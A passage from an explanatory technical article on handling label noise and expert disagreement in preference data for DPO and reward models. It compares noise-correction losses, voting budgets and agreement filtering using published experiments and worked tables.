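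An older method, conservative DPO, replaces every label with a soft label of 1 − ε, which in effect adds the flips a second time. If everyone prefers A and 20% of labels are flipped, ordinary DPO trains the model toward a probability of 80%, while conservative DPO with ε = 0.2 trains it toward only 68%. Vote shares avoid this problem because they differ from item to item, whereas conservative DPO softens a 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote by the same amount.

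Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a task where GPT-2 Large continued film reviews in a positive tone. DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the ordinary loss scored 0.78, the conservative loss 0.87 and the robust loss 0.94. The conservative loss did worse than the ordinary one in DPO but better with a separate reward model, although they describe the two sets of results as similar.

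### When the guessed flip rate is wrong

Projects have to estimate the flip rate, for instance from agreement between experts. If the estimate is e, the robust loss trains the model toward a probability of (p′ − e)/(1 − 2e). The table shows the resulting leads when the true flip rate is 20%.

| Guessed rate | Lead if 70% truly prefer A | Lead if 90% truly prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary DPO) | 0.49 | 1.05 |
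| 10% | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| 25% | 1.05 | 3.89 |
| 30% | 1.39 | No limit |

When correcting for label noise, it is safer to guess the noise rate too low than too high. A low guess leaves the leads too small but still improves on no correction, while a high guess exaggerates them. If the guess exceeds the share of labels that favour B, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as A's lead grows, so only early stopping or the limits of the model restrict that growth.

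The same problem arises if a project treats real disagreement as error. Suppose 62% of physicians prefer A, 38% prefer B, and all of them record their preference correctly. A project that assumes a 20% flip rate would wrongly adjust the share who prefer A to 70%.

The true noise rate in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues is unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried assumed rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% worked best. Im and Li cite estimates of more than 25% for the same data. The lower rate may have worked best because overcorrection is risky, or because the estimates count disagreement as error. With Llama-2-7B, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. The team chose the 10% setting using part of the test set, which may slightly favour robust DPO.

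A single flip rate also describes a panel's labels poorly, because the error rate depends on how the vote split. At q = 0.7, a 3–0 label is wrong 7% of the time and a 2–1 label 30% of the time. A project that has kept the vote counts can use a different flip rate in the loss for each vote split.

Newer methods try to identify which labels are reliable. Qu and colleagues train a small network to weight each item so that the model's preferences stay stable when a prompt is translated into Chinese and back. In their tests with randomly flipped labels, the method's gains over other DPO variants were largest at medium and high noise rates. Pan and colleagues' reward model ignores a set share of its training samples, those whose labels conflict with the labels of similar texts.

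Neither approach protects much against a mistake that the whole panel makes. A preference for answers with invented citations can remain after translation, and similar answers that share the same wrong label don't conflict with each other. Pan and colleagues' method might even discard a correct label on a rare drug interaction because it differs from the labels around it.

### The same votes spent differently

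Im and Li's factor allows a rough comparison of panels that use the same number of votes. If N items with a flip rate of ε are worth N(1 − 2ε)² clean ones, 3,000 votes from experts with q = 0.7 are worth the following number of clean items.

| Votes per item | Items | Wrong majority labels | Clean items' worth, majority labels | Clean items' worth, separate votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 30% | 480 | 480 |
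| 3 | 1,000 | 22% | 323 | 480 |
| 5 | 600 | 16% | 272 | 480 |

Collecting one vote on each of many items works better than collecting a majority label on fewer items, as it does when the goal is to choose between two judges. Keeping the votes on each item separate, instead of combining them into a majority label, removes the loss. This fits Cheng and colleagues' theory, in which the precision of a correctly specified model depends only on the total number of votes. If the model is misspecified, separate votes on the same item help less than votes on new items. New items also expose the model to more kinds of question, a benefit the table doesn't include.

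The calculation assumes that items cost nothing to prepare and are equally hard. If preparing an item costs as much as one vote, a single vote per item and a majority of three are about equally good. If it costs as much as six votes, as in the *GDPval* example, the best majority panel has about seven experts.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether information about disagreement improves a reward model in *Beyond the Binary*. They had no panel votes, so they asked Llama 3 70B to judge each training pair ten times. They trained the reward model to score the winner higher by a larger margin when the ten votes agreed. For the test, three people looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each output.

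The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.73 to 0.75 on the four datasets used in training, and from 0.38 to 0.49 on two new ones. The second gain was measured on 50 pairs and could be chance. The comparison also wasn't perfectly controlled, because the baseline was a published model, while the team trained its own version and tuned the learning rate. Using a margin also differs from using a soft label, because on a 5–5 item the margin is zero but the loss still pushes the model towards whichever output was originally labelled as better.

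### Training only on items with high agreement

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) asked whether high-agreement labels produce better behaviour. They used people's choices between pairs of videos to train a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run. Fifty crowdworkers judged each pair. From about 200 pairs in the first round, they trained on the 100 with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest agreement or 100 chosen at random. A score of 1 means the walker performed as well as one trained on the task's real reward.

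| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random pairs | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 pairs with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 pairs with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random pairs beat high-agreement pairs on two tasks, and the small difference on the third was within one standard deviation. The comparison favours filtering for agreement, because it doesn't count the cost of collecting votes on all 200 pairs to find the 100 with the highest agreement. Low-agreement pairs did worst on every task, so training only on close votes is not a good choice either.

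The result doesn't apply directly to a panel of three. With 50 votes, even a 60–40 preference produces the right majority more than nine times in ten, so the filter had few wrong labels to remove. Requiring unanimity in a panel of three removes many errors along with the close comparisons.

The crowd's labels matched the task's real reward on only 58% to 75% of first-round pairs, yet walkers trained on them did better at that stage than walkers trained on labels computed from the reward. Metcalf and colleagues suspect that ties helped, because the crowd could mark a pair as tied, while the computed labels included no ties. If so, some of the apparent noise was useful information about close comparisons.

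Gao and colleagues, by contrast, got better results after discarding more than half of their pairs and keeping only those that the judging model rated as clearly different. Filtering helped when the errors fell mostly on close pairs, made no difference when labels were flipped completely at random, and hurt when the threshold was so high that little data remained. However, their filter used the same model that defined the correct answers, and a real project doesn't have such a model.

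The rough measure of how many clean items a noisy set is worth gives a similar result for 1,000 items with three votes each. If all items are equally hard and q is 0.7, keeping only the 370 unanimous ones lowers the set's value from 323 clean items to 270. If half the items are easy and votes on the other half are random, the same filter raises the value from 223 to 270. Keeping only unanimous items helps when the discarded items contain almost no information and hurts when they contain a weak but real preference.

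Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, proved that clear preferences make learning easier. They bound regret, the true quality lost by picking the output with the highest estimated score. If the squared error of the scores falls to one eighth, the bound falls to one half in general, but to nearly one eighth if almost all preferences are far from even. The theorem assumes clear preferences in the questions the model will face, and deleting close items from the training set doesn't change those questions.

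The labels in these experiments came from reward models, random flips, a language model or crowdworkers, not from a real expert panel. Peng and colleagues trained on designers' votes, but they compared one designer's labels with a pool 20 times as large, so their result doesn't show how to allocate a fixed labeling budget. A direct test would collect five expert votes on every item, then train one model on a single vote per item, a second on the majority labels for a fifth of the items, and a third on all five votes for that same fifth. Experts who had not voted would then judge the models.
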